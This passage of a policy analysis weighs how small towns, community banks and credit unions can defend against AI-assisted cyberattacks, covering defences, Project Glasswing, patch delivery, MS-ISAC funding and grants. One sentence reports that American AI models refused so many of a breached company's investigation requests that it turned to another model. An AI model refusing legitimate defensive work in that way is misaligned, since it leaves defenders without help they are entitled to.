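No published study has measured how well each of these defences works against attackers using frontier AI, so judgements about them have to rest on reasoning. Defences that work by making an attack tedious or difficult are likely to lose value, because AI agents don't get tired and supply much of the skill an attacker lacks. Defences that remove the attacker's access, require a second person or speed up recovery should keep more of their value.

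Obscurity used to protect rarely used software, but it is probably the defence that AI weakens most. Training staff to spot suspicious emails also becomes less effective when AI can write a fluent, plausible message to each employee. Login codes that a caller can persuade someone to read out become less effective too. A hardware key is safer because it works only with the genuine website. In 2025 Marsh McLennan linked second factors that resist this kind of deception to a 9% lower chance of a breach than other second factors.

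Patching still works, but slow patching protects less. Deloitte's *Mid-market financial institutions cannot replicate the big banks’ responses* suggests fixing the most urgent flaws in internet-facing systems within 24 to 48 hours. A town with one IT employee can hardly do that without automatic updates.

Separate networks and monitoring work best together. Good barriers alone did not stop GPT-6.2 Astra on the British institute's test network, which no one was defending. Barriers that delay an intruder for several hours are much more useful if an outside team is watching and has permission to disconnect machines even when the town's employee is asleep.

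Even a very capable model cannot attack a server that the town has switched off, or a backup disk in a safe, over the network. Calling a payee back also holds up fairly well, because a criminal who uses AI to imitate the contractor's voice would still have to intercept a call to the contractor's real number. In the break-even model, payment checks also keep deterring attackers as break-ins get cheaper.

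### A bank with money for two measures

The small bank across from the town hall has already required a second login factor on every account and taken systems that don't need to be online off the internet, which mostly took staff time. It can afford two of three further measures this year: payment checks, outside monitoring and tested offline backups. Which two it should choose depends on how many large payments it sends, who hosts its accounts and whether its backups work.

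Two versions of the bank, with invented figures, illustrate how much these facts matter. The first sends many large payments, keeps its accounts at a core processor and has tested its backups. The second sends few large payments, runs its own servers and has never tested a backup. Each year, the first has a 10% chance of a fraudulent transfer and the second has a 1% chance, while both have a 5% chance of a ransomware attack. Payment checks stop four fifths of the fraud, monitoring halves the chance of a ransomware attack, and working backups halve the cost of an attack.

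The losses in the example are averages from the insurer At-Bay, which reports $286,000 for a fraudulent transfer. FF News gives At-Bay's average for ransomware as $422,000 at companies with less than $25 million in revenue. The example halves the ransomware loss for the first bank because an attack on the bank's office would not reach the accounts at the processor.

| Average loss avoided per year | Many payments, accounts at a processor, tested backups | Few payments, own servers, untested backups |
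|---|---|---|
| Payment checks | $23,000 | $2,300 |
| Outside monitoring | $5,300 | $10,600 |
| Tested offline backups | Nothing further | $10,600 |

The first bank should buy payment checks and monitoring, and the second should buy monitoring and backups. Monitoring and backups together would save the second bank about $15,800. This is less than the $21,200 total of their separate savings, because backups prevent less loss when fewer attacks succeed, but it is still more than the bank would save by pairing either one with payment checks. If AI tripled the chance of every kind of attack, all the savings would triple and each bank's choice would stay the same.

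These averages understate the value of protection to a bank that could not survive one large loss. They also leave out attacks on the core processor, which none of the three measures would prevent. Dortch advises community banks to ask their processor how it is responding to the new AI models, and points to free exercises for rehearsing an attack. Rehearsals may be worthwhile even for a bank that has spent its budget. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges key cybersecurity control reducing cyber risk* found that organisations that rehearsed regularly were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident, though selection may explain some of the difference here too.

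### Isolating or replacing an old system

The town's billing program will never receive another patch. Coalition found that organisations with unsupported software were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim, according to Woods and Seymour's review. Organisations that keep old software may also neglect other things, so replacing the program would probably not cut the town's risk by that much.

Isolating the program is quicker. The town can move it to its own network with no internet connection and let only the two computers that prepare bills reach it. Residents can still pay online if a clerk copies the balances to the payment website each night, because the website never needs to connect to the program. Deloitte recommends separate networks and closer monitoring for systems that a firm cannot patch immediately. This fails if someone reconnects the program for convenience, so the IT employee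 has to check regularly that it is still isolated.

If isolating the old system costs $10,000 to set up and $5,000 a year to maintain, three years of isolation would cost $25,000, compared with, say, $150,000 for a new system. The town would still have to buy the new system eventually, so the $25,000 pays for time to plan the move properly. TSB's failed migration shows why that time could be worth the money. But isolation doesn't fix ageing hardware or the town's reliance on the one clerk who knows how the program bills the 40 houses on the shared well.

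Immediate replacement makes more sense for a system that has to stay online, because the town cannot isolate it. The billing program can work offline, so the council should isolate it this year and set a date for replacing it before the clerk retires. Without a date, the town could easily treat isolation as permanent and end up replacing the program in a hurry when the hardware fails.

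## Whether AI-assisted defence reaches small institutions

A town or small bank can isolate a flawed program, but usually only the program's maker can repair it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave some of the largest software makers its Mythos Preview model so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic did not name any town or community bank among its partners. These institutions were meant to benefit indirectly, since they run their offices on software from companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Cisco.

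### Who received the model

The 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, make many of the operating systems, browsers, cloud services and network devices that other organisations depend on. Anthropic offered them and about 40 other organisations up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a town of 5,000 could not reach that scale, but an attack on a large core banking processor might. Anthropic did not publish the new members' names, so a small bank has to ask its processor whether it is one of them.

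Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. The company was also scanning open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026) quotes a public tally from the same date in which Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 97, or 6%. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic said it had probably missed some patches. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down to give them more time to write fixes. Small institutions did not yet have a patch to install for most of these flaws.

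### What firms with access achieved

The best evidence on the partners' results is Mosk's study of publicly disclosed flaws. It compares 13 firms that had early access (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after it. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese firms from its models, so none of them could join later and distort the comparison. The study compares growth rates, so if disclosures tripled at the firms with access and rose by half at the Chinese firms, for example, the estimated effect would be a doubling.

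The estimated increase is about 120%, or 36 extra flaws a month at a firm that used to disclose 29. High-impact flaws rose by about 150%. Adding nine Russian firms to the comparison group made almost no difference. When Mosk tested a false launch date one year earlier, the increase disappeared, as it should if access to the model caused it. The firms also don't seem to have been clearing a backlog, because the median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

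The firms fixed flaws as quickly as before. Mosk checked this with flaws that an outside programme, the Zero Day Initiative, had reported to software makers, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But this test covers only flaws that makers had fixed and disclosed. The partners had not yet disclosed most of the 10,000 flaws that Anthropic counted, and those may be in a backlog that the study does not cover.

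Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But in a separate comparison with 26 large firms outside China, the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share can fall without any reduction in attacks if more flaws are published. For example, if attackers exploit six of 400 published flaws in one month and six of 900 in a later month, the share drops from 1.5% to 0.7%. The extra flaws published after the launch were apparently ones that attackers had not been using. Fixing them may prevent later attacks, but six months of data are too few to show this, and Mosk calls the decline in the share "suggestive".

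Outside researchers, many of whom earn rewards for reporting flaws, turned to other companies' software. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than one who had never worked on it. The same researcher reported about two and a half times as many flaws as the other in the code of other non-Chinese firms. An earlier trend may explain part of the drop. This shift could help small institutions that use less prominent products. It probably won't help secure the hypothetical town's billing program, because few researchers could get a copy and its maker is unlikely to pay for reports.

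The study's main weakness is that Anthropic chose the firms with access, all of them large and American. The Chinese firms are mostly much smaller and follow different disclosure rules. Disclosures by the firms with access rose by only about 40% relative to those by the 26 large firms outside China, although that comparison stops in May, before any of those 26 could have joined the programme. The exploitation result is also based on few cases, since only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws were known to have been attacked within three months of publication, compared with 59 at the firms with access. The Chinese firms also had other AI tools, so the study measures what Mythos Preview added to existing tools.

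For small institutions, the most important gap is that Mosk could see when makers released patches but not when users installed them. The study also follows attacks for at most three months after a flaw becomes public, so it would miss an attack in the fourth month on a town that still hadn't installed the patch. The number of the partners' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the large firms outside China, and that code makes it easier to attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

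### How a fix reaches a credit union

After a vendor fixes a flaw, the number of steps left before a hypothetical 30-employee credit union is protected depends on which of its systems contains the flaw.

| System with the flaw | Who installs the fix | Where the benefit can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud email | The cloud provider | Rarely, though the credit union still has to choose safe settings |
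| Staff laptops | Automatic updates | An employee keeps postponing the restart |
| Member accounts | The core processor | The processor is slow, and the credit union cannot check |
| Firewall | The manufacturer, then a service firm | Either one delays |
| Loan program written by a local contractor | The contractor | Nobody has searched its code |
| Unsupported document archive | Nobody | No patch will ever arrive |

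Murphy and Stone expected weak organisations to benefit indirectly as their suppliers' patches rolled out. The credit union benefits most where it has the least to do itself. Custom software is harder to protect this way because Glasswing's partners don't have its code. It may contain open-source components that Anthropic has scanned, but the contractor still has to notice any fix and rebuild the program.

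A published fix can even leave an institution worse off if it installs too few patches. Suppose that a flaw nobody has announced leads to an attack on the credit union with probability q. Once the patch is public, attackers know about the flaw, and the probability rises to r if the credit union hasn't installed it. If the credit union installs a share s of its patches in time, its average risk per flaw changes from q to (1 − s)r. It gains only if

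s > 1 − q/r

With invented values of 1% for q and 4% for r, the credit union has to install more than 75% of its patches in time to benefit. If AI makes attackers better at finding unannounced flaws and q rises to 3%, it has to install more than 25%. A slow institution therefore gains more from software makers finding flaws first as attackers get better at finding them. The document archive never gains, because its s is zero.

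### The dispute over access

Some officials wanted to take part directly rather than wait for indirect benefits. In May 2026, senior security officials from more than a dozen states wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google asking to join projects that test how well new models can hack, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Senator Chuck Schumer told the Department of Homeland Security that efforts such as Glasswing must include state and local governments (MeriTalk's *Schumer presses DHS for frontier AI cyber response plan for SLTT governments*).

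Axios also reported that state and local bodies were not rushing to get the models, because they lacked the staff to use them. Both reports can be true, since a state with its own security office could search for flaws in software that hundreds of its towns share, while a town with one IT employee would have no time to deal with the flaws found.

ProSight's *A Call to Action With Mythos in View* reports that some community bankers planned to rely on industry groups and large banks as "canaries in the coal mine". This makes sense for flaws in shared software, which a small bank couldn't repair anyway, but less sense for the bank's own forgotten accounts and unsafe settings, which no large bank will find for it. Lynne Johnston of the consulting firm Huron urged banks of all sizes to reassess their own defences instead of leaving the question to others.

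The AI companies differed mainly over how fast to widen access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* argued in April against confining such abilities to a few selected organisations. But Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that OpenAI vetted users of its less restricted models, and that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools, but said in June that nobody had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

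Institutions that get access to advanced AI models can lose it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models for everyone after the June export controls. The controls covered only foreign users, but Anthropic could not quickly tell them from domestic ones. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

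Woodward and Rogoyski write mainly about the danger to countries that depend on foreign AI, which they see as still to come because basic security failings explain most intrusions today. But an American town would also have lost access to both models. Patches already installed would have kept working, but a monitoring service built on either model would have stopped. A town buying such a service should therefore ask which model the supplier would switch to if its current one became unavailable.

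Safeguards can also hinder defenders. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), an OpenAI model breached a company, which then used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests. A town under attack could have the same problem with a public model.

### What the laboratories now offer

In June, Anthropic made its first offer for local governments: $15 million in credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with up to $100,000 for each of the smaller ones (StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*). GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) reports that the program is limited to 100 members, about 0.1% of America's local governments. It also says members would test Mythos, but SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and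 local governments* lists Claude Opus 4.8, the code-scanning tool Claude Security and the programming tool Claude Code. SC Media's account is more specific and probably right.

The British institute's long test attacks cost roughly $85 each with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At similar prices, $100,000 in credits would buy a small town more than 1,000 sessions of that length, but the credits would not pay for the IT employee's time to act on the results.

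OpenAI's offer is much larger. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced on 3 September, commits $1 billion to subsidised models, training and technical support. The American part covers local governments, water systems and regional banks, among others, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* says that it also covers community banks, and that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants defenders to use within six months.

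If OpenAI divided the whole sum among America's roughly 99,000 community banks, smaller credit unions and local governments, each would get about $10,000. The real average would be lower, because electricity companies, charities and foreign organisations can benefit too. Six months is also short for a council that buys new technology once a year. A week later OpenAI offered its models for defenders at half price to verified government bodies, including local and tribal ones. That discount may matter more to a town once the free credits run out.

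Anthropic's later programmes mostly help small institutions through other organisations. In August it set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In October it replaced Glasswing's access arrangements with three tiers open to qualifying security professionals. The firm that runs a small town's firewall might qualify even though the town's own IT employee may not. Two days later the company announced free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help protect power, water and transport systems. In the same announcement Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the work so far had not reduced the risk enough.

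Most of the measured results come from large organisations or software makers. Anthropic says companies used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, but they were fixing their own code, which a town or small bank seldom does. Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A community bank could use the same kind of help, but this is one success that the seller chose to publish, without a count of missed frauds or false alarms. Neither company appears to have published figures showing that its offers made a town or community bank safer.

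The Center for Internet Security began a pilot in September that may show whether AI helps public bodies of different sizes find risks sooner and decide what to fix first. OpenAI is its partner, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026), so the results will be more convincing if the center also publishes what didn't work.

### Whether small institutions will use the tools

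Murphy and Stone doubted that weak organisations would adopt defensive AI quickly, because fitting it to each one's systems takes work and running it costs money. Hosted tools partly address these problems. The supplier runs the model and builds it into a product the customer already uses, so a town doesn't need to learn about AI. SecurityBrief Asia reported in September that more than 35 products and services were adding OpenAI's security models in this way. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* describes similar arrangements between Anthropic and its partners.

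The savings in time could be large. Suppose the firm in the city looks after 60 towns, and fitting a monitoring tool to the first takes 40 hours. Most of the towns have the same firewall and office software, so each of the other 59 takes only four hours, mostly spent on software particular to that town, such as the billing program. The total is 276 hours, compared with 2,400 if every town did the work alone.

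Hosted tools reach only institutions that already have a supplier, and more than half of the smallest businesses in the British survey had no outside security provider. A tool with access to 60 towns' networks is also an attractive target, because a thief who steals the supplier's password can change any settings the supplier can. Each town should therefore let the tool disconnect a suspicious machine but require a person's approval for anything that opens access.

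Hosting also doesn't determine who makes the repairs. An AI tool can show the IT employee that only three of this month's 40 patches affect the town's machines, which would save days of reading. It can install some of them itself, but when the flaw is in the billing program, it can only raise an alert.

The Center for Internet Security could use its pilot to measure how much the tools help by recording how many days each member takes to install an urgent patch before and after getting them. If more organisations apply than the pilot can take, the Center could choose among them at random and collect the same figures from those not chosen.

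## Shared security services and public funding

Watching for alerts, like installing a monitoring tool, costs each town less when many towns share the work, because a security desk needs someone on duty all 168 hours of the week whether it covers one town hall or a hundred.

### Why small institutions gain from sharing

Suppose a desk costs $500,000 a year to staff, and each town it watches adds $500 for software and extra alerts. If n towns share the desk, each pays

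$500,000/n + $500

In an invented example, one town would pay $500,500 to run a monitoring desk alone. Ten towns sharing the desk would pay $50,500 each, and 200 would pay $3,000 each. Growing from 200 towns to 1,000 would save each town only another $2,000, and probably less, because a desk that size would need several analysts at once. The example suggests that a regional centre can achieve most of the savings from shared monitoring.

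Warnings work better across a much larger group, because any member may be the first victim. In March 2026, soon after the conflict in Iran began, the MS-ISAC, the information-sharing centre for American state and local governments, identified possible targets on its members' networks. It warned 57 organisations in under an hour, according to *Advancing Collective Cyber Defense Across the SLTT Community* (Kizzee, 2026). That would be fast enough to help even against the intrusions in India that took a few hours. But a warning can't help a town hall that is closed for the weekend, so the hypothetical town also needs a monitoring desk or somebody with permission to act out of hours.

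A town deciding on its own may turn down membership in a shared security service even when the total benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose membership costs $1,000 a year, the warnings are worth $600 to the town, and reports from the town's network are worth $900 to the other members. Joining would produce $1,500 of benefit for $1,000, but the town would sensibly stay out because it would receive only $600 of that benefit. This is another case of the externality problem, which is the best economic argument for a subsidy.

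### Forms of sharing

| Form | What institutions share | What each one still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing centre | Warnings, and help after an attack | Read the warnings and act on them |
| Regional monitoring centre | Analysts who watch day and night | Install the software and let analysts disconnect machines |
| Visiting adviser | An expert's time | Carry out the advice |
| State-wide purchasing | Bargaining power and paperwork | Enrol, and install what the state bought |
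| Shared backup scheme for banks | A common format and a plan for restoring accounts | Make the copy every night, or check that the core processor does |

Texas has opened regional monitoring centres at public universities, beginning with Angelo State University. Students work there alongside professionals, which helps train people for a field that is short of staff. Illinois has sent advisers called "cyber navigators" to county election offices since 2018. An adviser who spent two days in each town could visit about 100 towns a year and would probably find forgotten accounts and needless remote connections, which software makers cannot fix.

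Statewide purchasing mainly avoids duplication. According to ITIF, each of Pennsylvania's 67 counties had built its own security arrangements before the state set up shared services.

American banks have a backup scheme called Sheltered Harbor. Each night a participating bank, or its processor, stores an encrypted copy of customers' account data in a standard format, separate from the bank's network. If an attack destroys the bank's records, another company can use the copy to restore basic service. The scheme is meant for disasters, so it would do little for customers during an outage of a day or two.

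### The MS-ISAC after federal funding

The MS-ISAC used to serve roughly 19,000 members for free, according to StateScoop. Its 2025 budget was $27 million, Smart Cities Dive reported, or about $1,400 per member, which would hardly pay for a town to hire a specialist for two weeks.

In March 2025 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, cut more than half of the remaining budget that year for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC). The cut was reportedly between $8.3 million and $10 million. The rest of the federal money stopped when CISA's agreement with MS-ISAC's parent, the Center for Internet Security, ended on 30 September. The government said the funding duplicated other federal programmes, according to GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*. *CISA Strengthens Commitment to SLTT Governments* describes the grants, free tools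 and expert advice that the agency offers instead.

For several months the Center for Internet Security spent about $1 million a month of its own money to keep the services going, then began charging members fees based on their size. By mid-2026 more than 5,000 organisations had joined under the new model, according to the Center's *Standing Strong Together*. That is about a quarter of the old membership. Some cities and counties couldn't afford the fees, and some states had already passed their budgets for the year, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*.

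Protection may have fallen less than membership. Joining used to be free, so the old total probably included towns that signed up but never used the services. Former members can also still get basic information through a free programme called MS-ISAC Connect.

High fixed costs make the new model fragile. If 5,000 members had to cover the old $27 million budget, they would pay an average of $5,400 each. More would then leave, and the average would rise again. The centre tries to prevent this by offering discounts to small governments and promoting the value of membership. Kizzee cites an unnamed 2025 study that put the market value of the services at more than $200,000 for a single organisation. But members benefit only from the losses the services prevent and any spending they replace, and a town that would never have spent $200,000 on security isn't replacing that much.

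### Eligible governments and actual members

A state can avoid this problem by buying one membership that covers every public body within its borders. Sixteen states had done so by November 2026, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). Route Fifty's *'It's not over'* (February 2026) counts 24 states, but that figure includes states with any form of membership, and some of those memberships cover only the state's own agencies.

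The Center for Internet Security says that these state-wide memberships extend eligibility to more than 25,000 local governments and agencies, which is more than the MS-ISAC ever served free. But only about 5,000 organisations have joined, including some that pay their own fees, so at most about a fifth of the eligible bodies have enrolled.

Texas has the same gap. The state's membership covered more than 6,000 public bodies, about 1,500 of which had already joined the centre. The rest could join free but had to sign up individually on the centre's website. The contract ran only until 5 November 2026, so a town's access also depends on its state continuing to pay.

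### What Tennessee bought with $21 million

Tennessee has given the most detailed public account of what federal money has bought for local governments. Its chief information officer, Darby (2026), told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the state had received about $21 million over four cycles of the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program. The program had secured 89,684 devices and trained 21,236 local government employees. Tennessee kept 5% for administration and directed nearly all the rest to local governments, some of which had no IT staff and had never monitored their computers.

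The $21 million comes to about $234 for each of the 89,684 devices. The federal cost per device was lower than that, because the money also paid for training, firewalls, disaster-recovery systems and outside IT management. Even at $234 each, protecting 40 computers in the hypothetical town would cost about $9,400. But the monitoring software needs a continuing subscription, and Darby warned that local governments would lose it without further funding.

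The numbers of devices secured and employees trained don't show how many attacks the programme prevented, which would be hard to measure even across a whole state. The Minnesota figures suggested roughly one ransomware attack a year for every 80 local public bodies. At that rate, the 680 or so Tennessee organisations that became eligible for grants would suffer eight or nine attacks a year. If the programme halved that number, it would prevent about four attacks a year, but a drop of that size in any one year could easily be due to chance.

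The same rough figures can be used to estimate whether the spending was worthwhile. Tennessee received a little over $5 million per cycle. If each cycle funded one year of protection and prevented four ransomware attacks, the programme would break even on ransomware alone if each attack would have cost about $1.3 million. The average recovery cost in the Sophos survey is higher, at $1.7 million, but it comes from larger organisations. The programme is worth more if it also prevents fraudulent payments or keeps an ambulance dispatch system running.

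Darby also reported that organisations that took part for three years improved their overall security "maturity" by 19.2%. The figure comes from the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, in which public bodies score themselves from one to seven. The charts submitted with the testimony cover 208 organisations that completed the review every year from 2023 to 2025. Their average score for detecting attacks rose most, from 2.98 to 4.05. A score of four means a body has partly documented its standards or procedures, and five means it is putting them into practice or has formally accepted the risk. On average, the organisations had made progress but still rated themselves some way short of having tested defences.

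These 208 organisations were probably more diligent than the others, since they completed a long questionnaire three years in a row. Future figures may be harder to find. In June 2026 the federal emergency agency, FEMA, stopped requiring grant recipients to complete the review, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Grant Funding*.

### Where the federal grants stand

Congress created the grant programme in 2021 and required states to direct at least 80% of the money to local services. Accounts differ on whether it has legally expired. Quinlan (2026) wrote in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities* that it expired in September 2025. ITIF says Congress extended it to September 2026 without adding money. That fits better with the testimony of New York's security director, who was still warning of its "imminent expiration"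 in May. Either way, Congress had provided no money for new rounds.

The House advanced the PILLAR Act, which would fund the programme until 2033, but the bill stalled in the Senate. State technology leaders were still asking for renewal on 2 November 2026, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026). In June a coalition of state and local associations had asked for $300 million for one year, roughly the programme's past average. If 80% of that were split equally among the 91,438 local governments, each would get about $2,600, enough to secure 11 devices at Tennessee's maximum price.

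Grant money from earlier years is still reaching towns. Washington State's technology agency, WaTech, received more than 200 applications for $5.35 million from the 2025 round and expected to choose recipients by the end of October 2026. An equal split would give each applicant less than $27,000. Wisconsin was taking applications for 2024 money until 30 October 2026, according to the Wisconsin Division of Enterprise Technology's *Cybersecurity Grants*. Grants this slow can pay for a new firewall, but they can't help a town respond to a flaw that attackers exploit within hours. Darby asked Congress for a separate emergency fund that could approve requests in days.

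The rules on what grants can buy have also changed repeatedly. In 2025 the government barred states from spending them on MS-ISAC membership. In June 2026 FEMA allowed them to buy individual services from the Center for Internet Security, but not a bundled membership. The rule appears to have changed again since, because the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* announced that grants could now pay for membership too. A town that budgets once a year would struggle to plan around these changes. Senator Mark Warner proposes funding the MS-ISAC directly again, through a bill introduced in June and described in GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026).

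Sharing warnings also depends on a law that protects companies from liability when they exchange threat information. A temporary extension keeps that protection only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks and utilities want Congress to extend it to 2035. If the protection lapses, a bank's lawyers may delay a warning that other banks need the same day.

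### Proposals and help from other bodies

ITIF makes ten proposals for state and local governments. Three would make the grants permanent, let local governments sponsor students in a federal scholarship scheme in return for later service, and set up regional training centres. Three more would improve coordination between levels of government, create a coordination centre in each state, and extend the agreement under which states lend each other emergency workers to cover cyberattacks. Another three would set minimum standards for government technology, strengthen purchasing and reporting rules, and pay for security tools designed for public bodies. The tenth would replace ransom payments with dedicated security funding.

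Permanent grants and a state coordination centre would probably help the hypothetical town most. Monitoring requires an annual subscription, which a one-off grant can't sustain, and the centre could do work that the town has no staff for. The scholarships would help less at first, since a town of 5,000 would have trouble paying a graduate after the sponsorship ended. ITIF notes that small governments sometimes leave grant money unused because applying and reporting take too much staff time. If a state buys a service for all its towns, they avoid most of that work.

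*Grant Helps Users Prepare for Cyber Events* (gHale, 2026) reports that a centre at the University of Texas at San Antonio has $7.6 million in continued federal funding to help states, localities, tribes and territories prepare for attacks. Smart Cities Dive reports that the National League of Cities has joined with a company called CyberAlliance to offer risk assessments, workshops and comparisons with other cities. An assessment can help a council decide what to fix first, but the council still needs someone to do the work.

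The US Treasury's Project Fortress, which began under the Biden administration, offers banks a feed of threat information and free scans for weaknesses that outsiders can reach. A small bank will probably find the scans more useful, because it can pass a short list of problems to its service firm. The feed is of little use without staff or software to process it.

The community bankers' trade association has published an AI security guide. According to Dortch, it tells banks to ask their main suppliers whether AI features are already active in the bank's systems and whether the supplier will give notice before switching on more. It also advises planning for several incidents at once, such as a supplier failure during a problem at a branch. The association could save its members work by asking each large core processor these questions once and sharing the answers. Its most recent exercise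 with CISA drew more than 400 bankers. Even if each came from a different bank, they would represent only about a tenth of America's community banks.

Wales has gone further with shared monitoring. In 2024 it opened CymruSOC, a national centre where a private company, Socura, watches the networks of councils and fire services around the clock. When analysts find a threat at one council, they can warn the others. This model is easier to run in Wales than in an American state, because Wales has only 22 principal councils, with an average of about 140,000 residents. Minnesota has more than 2,600 cities and townships, many of which have no IT employee to install the software or answer the centre's calls.

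### Risks of sharing

A shared service can fail for everyone at once, as the suppliers to small banks did. If a monitoring desk stops working, towns can still send out water bills, though nobody is watching their networks. Faulty monitoring software is more dangerous, because it has deep access to every machine it protects. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A state could limit this risk by installing each update on 1% of its devices first (about 900 in Tennessee) and waiting before updating the rest.

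A shared centre may also hold a list of its members' weaknesses, which would be very useful to an attacker. It should store assessments separately from its everyday systems and delete the details of each weakness once the town has fixed it. These risks are manageable, and for a town that would otherwise have no monitoring, they are probably smaller than the risk of defending itself alone.

Some officials worry that free services encourage local governments to neglect security. Federal grants require a local contribution to prevent this. In Wisconsin's 2025 round the contribution is 40%, so a town would have to pay $8,000 towards a $20,000 project. A contribution shows that a council takes the project seriously, but it also excludes councils that can't afford it. An official in North Dakota told StateScoop that the rising contributions became untenable for many of the local governments taking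 part there.

The fall in MS-ISAC membership after fees began could mean that towns didn't value the service or that they couldn't pay for it, so it doesn't settle whether to charge fees. It would be better to ask towns for work instead of money. In return for free monitoring, a town might have to keep a list of its machines, name someone to answer the phone at night and install urgent patches within an agreed time. A state adviser could help the weakest towns meet these terms.

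Towns that never enrol are harder to help. Tennessee contacted more than 1,500 organisations, but only about 680 became eligible for grants and nearly 300 joined the MS-ISAC. Tennessee was unusually active, so other states may do worse. Even when a service is free, a town clerk may not know about it or may distrust an email offering it.

States can provide some services without waiting for towns to apply. They can scan every town's internet-facing systems and phone the towns where they find serious flaws, provided the law allows it. They can also ask the service firms that already look after many towns to enrol those towns together, with each council's consent. To monitor computers inside a town hall, someone still has to install software on each one, so a state that wants to reach the smallest towns has to pay for the installation visit as well as the subscription.

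## Supervision of small banks and their technology suppliers

Government supervisors can inspect a bank and order changes, so banks have less freedom to neglect their security than towns, which can ignore offers of free security monitoring.

### What a supervisor can do

Bank supervisors set standards, examine banks against them, require reports of serious incidents and order banks to fix weaknesses. American standards require every bank to have a written security programme that suits its size and complexity. Examiners check whether the programme works in practice, for example by comparing the bank's list of computers with its patching records. If they find a problem, they usually start with a private written criticism that the board has to answer. If the bank still does nothing, they can issue a formal order or a fine.

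An American bank must tell its regulator about a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). Regulators have promised to tell banks about breaches of the regulators' own systems within 72 hours, but only in an unenforceable memo. Banks have reason to want a firmer promise because examiners' files describe the weaknesses of thousands of banks.

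Bank examinations are too infrequent for examiners to find a particular missing patch before attackers do. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* that as many as 188 more community banks, about 5% of the total, may soon qualify for an examination every 18 months under a recent housing law. If a weakness appears at a random time, the next examination is nine months away on average under that schedule, compared with six months under a yearly one. Examiners can do more good by checking whether a bank has a reliable way to find and install patches between visits than by looking for individual missing patches.

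### Why examiners might start with the processor

A small bank cannot patch its core processor's systems, so an examiner who visits only the bank cannot get them patched either. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) warns that incidents can spread quickly through common service providers.

Examiners could protect more banks by examining a shared processor than by visiting banks individually, as an invented example shows. Suppose 300 small banks share a processor. Each bank has a 2% chance a year of a serious breach through its own systems, and the processor has a 1% chance a year of a breach that affects all 300. An examination halves the risk it covers. With 300 working days, examiners could spend ten days at each of 30 banks, which would prevent an average of 0.3 bank breaches a year. If they spent all 300 days at the processor, they would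 spare an average of 1.5 banks a year from a breach. Even if the examination cut the processor's risk by only a tenth, it would protect as many banks on average as the 30 visits.

The comparison holds only if the processor accounts for a large part of the risk. Examining a core processor would miss side systems like those that attackers used in South Korea, so someone still has to examine the bank itself.

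### What the authorities asked for in 2026

Between April and August, an international body and financial authorities in Australia, Britain and New York issued statements on frontier AI. None of the statements created a new rule.

| Authority | Request concerning suppliers | Terms for small firms |
|---|---|---|
| APRA, Australia (30 April) | Map the whole chain of AI suppliers and secure audit rights | Manage risks in proportion to size, scale and complexity |
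| UK authorities (15 May) | Be ready to fix flaws that suppliers find, in large numbers | None |
| New York financial regulator (21 May) | Work with suppliers on finding and fixing flaws | Measures depend on each firm's circumstances |
| Financial Stability Board (August) | Make critical suppliers more resilient | None in its published summary |

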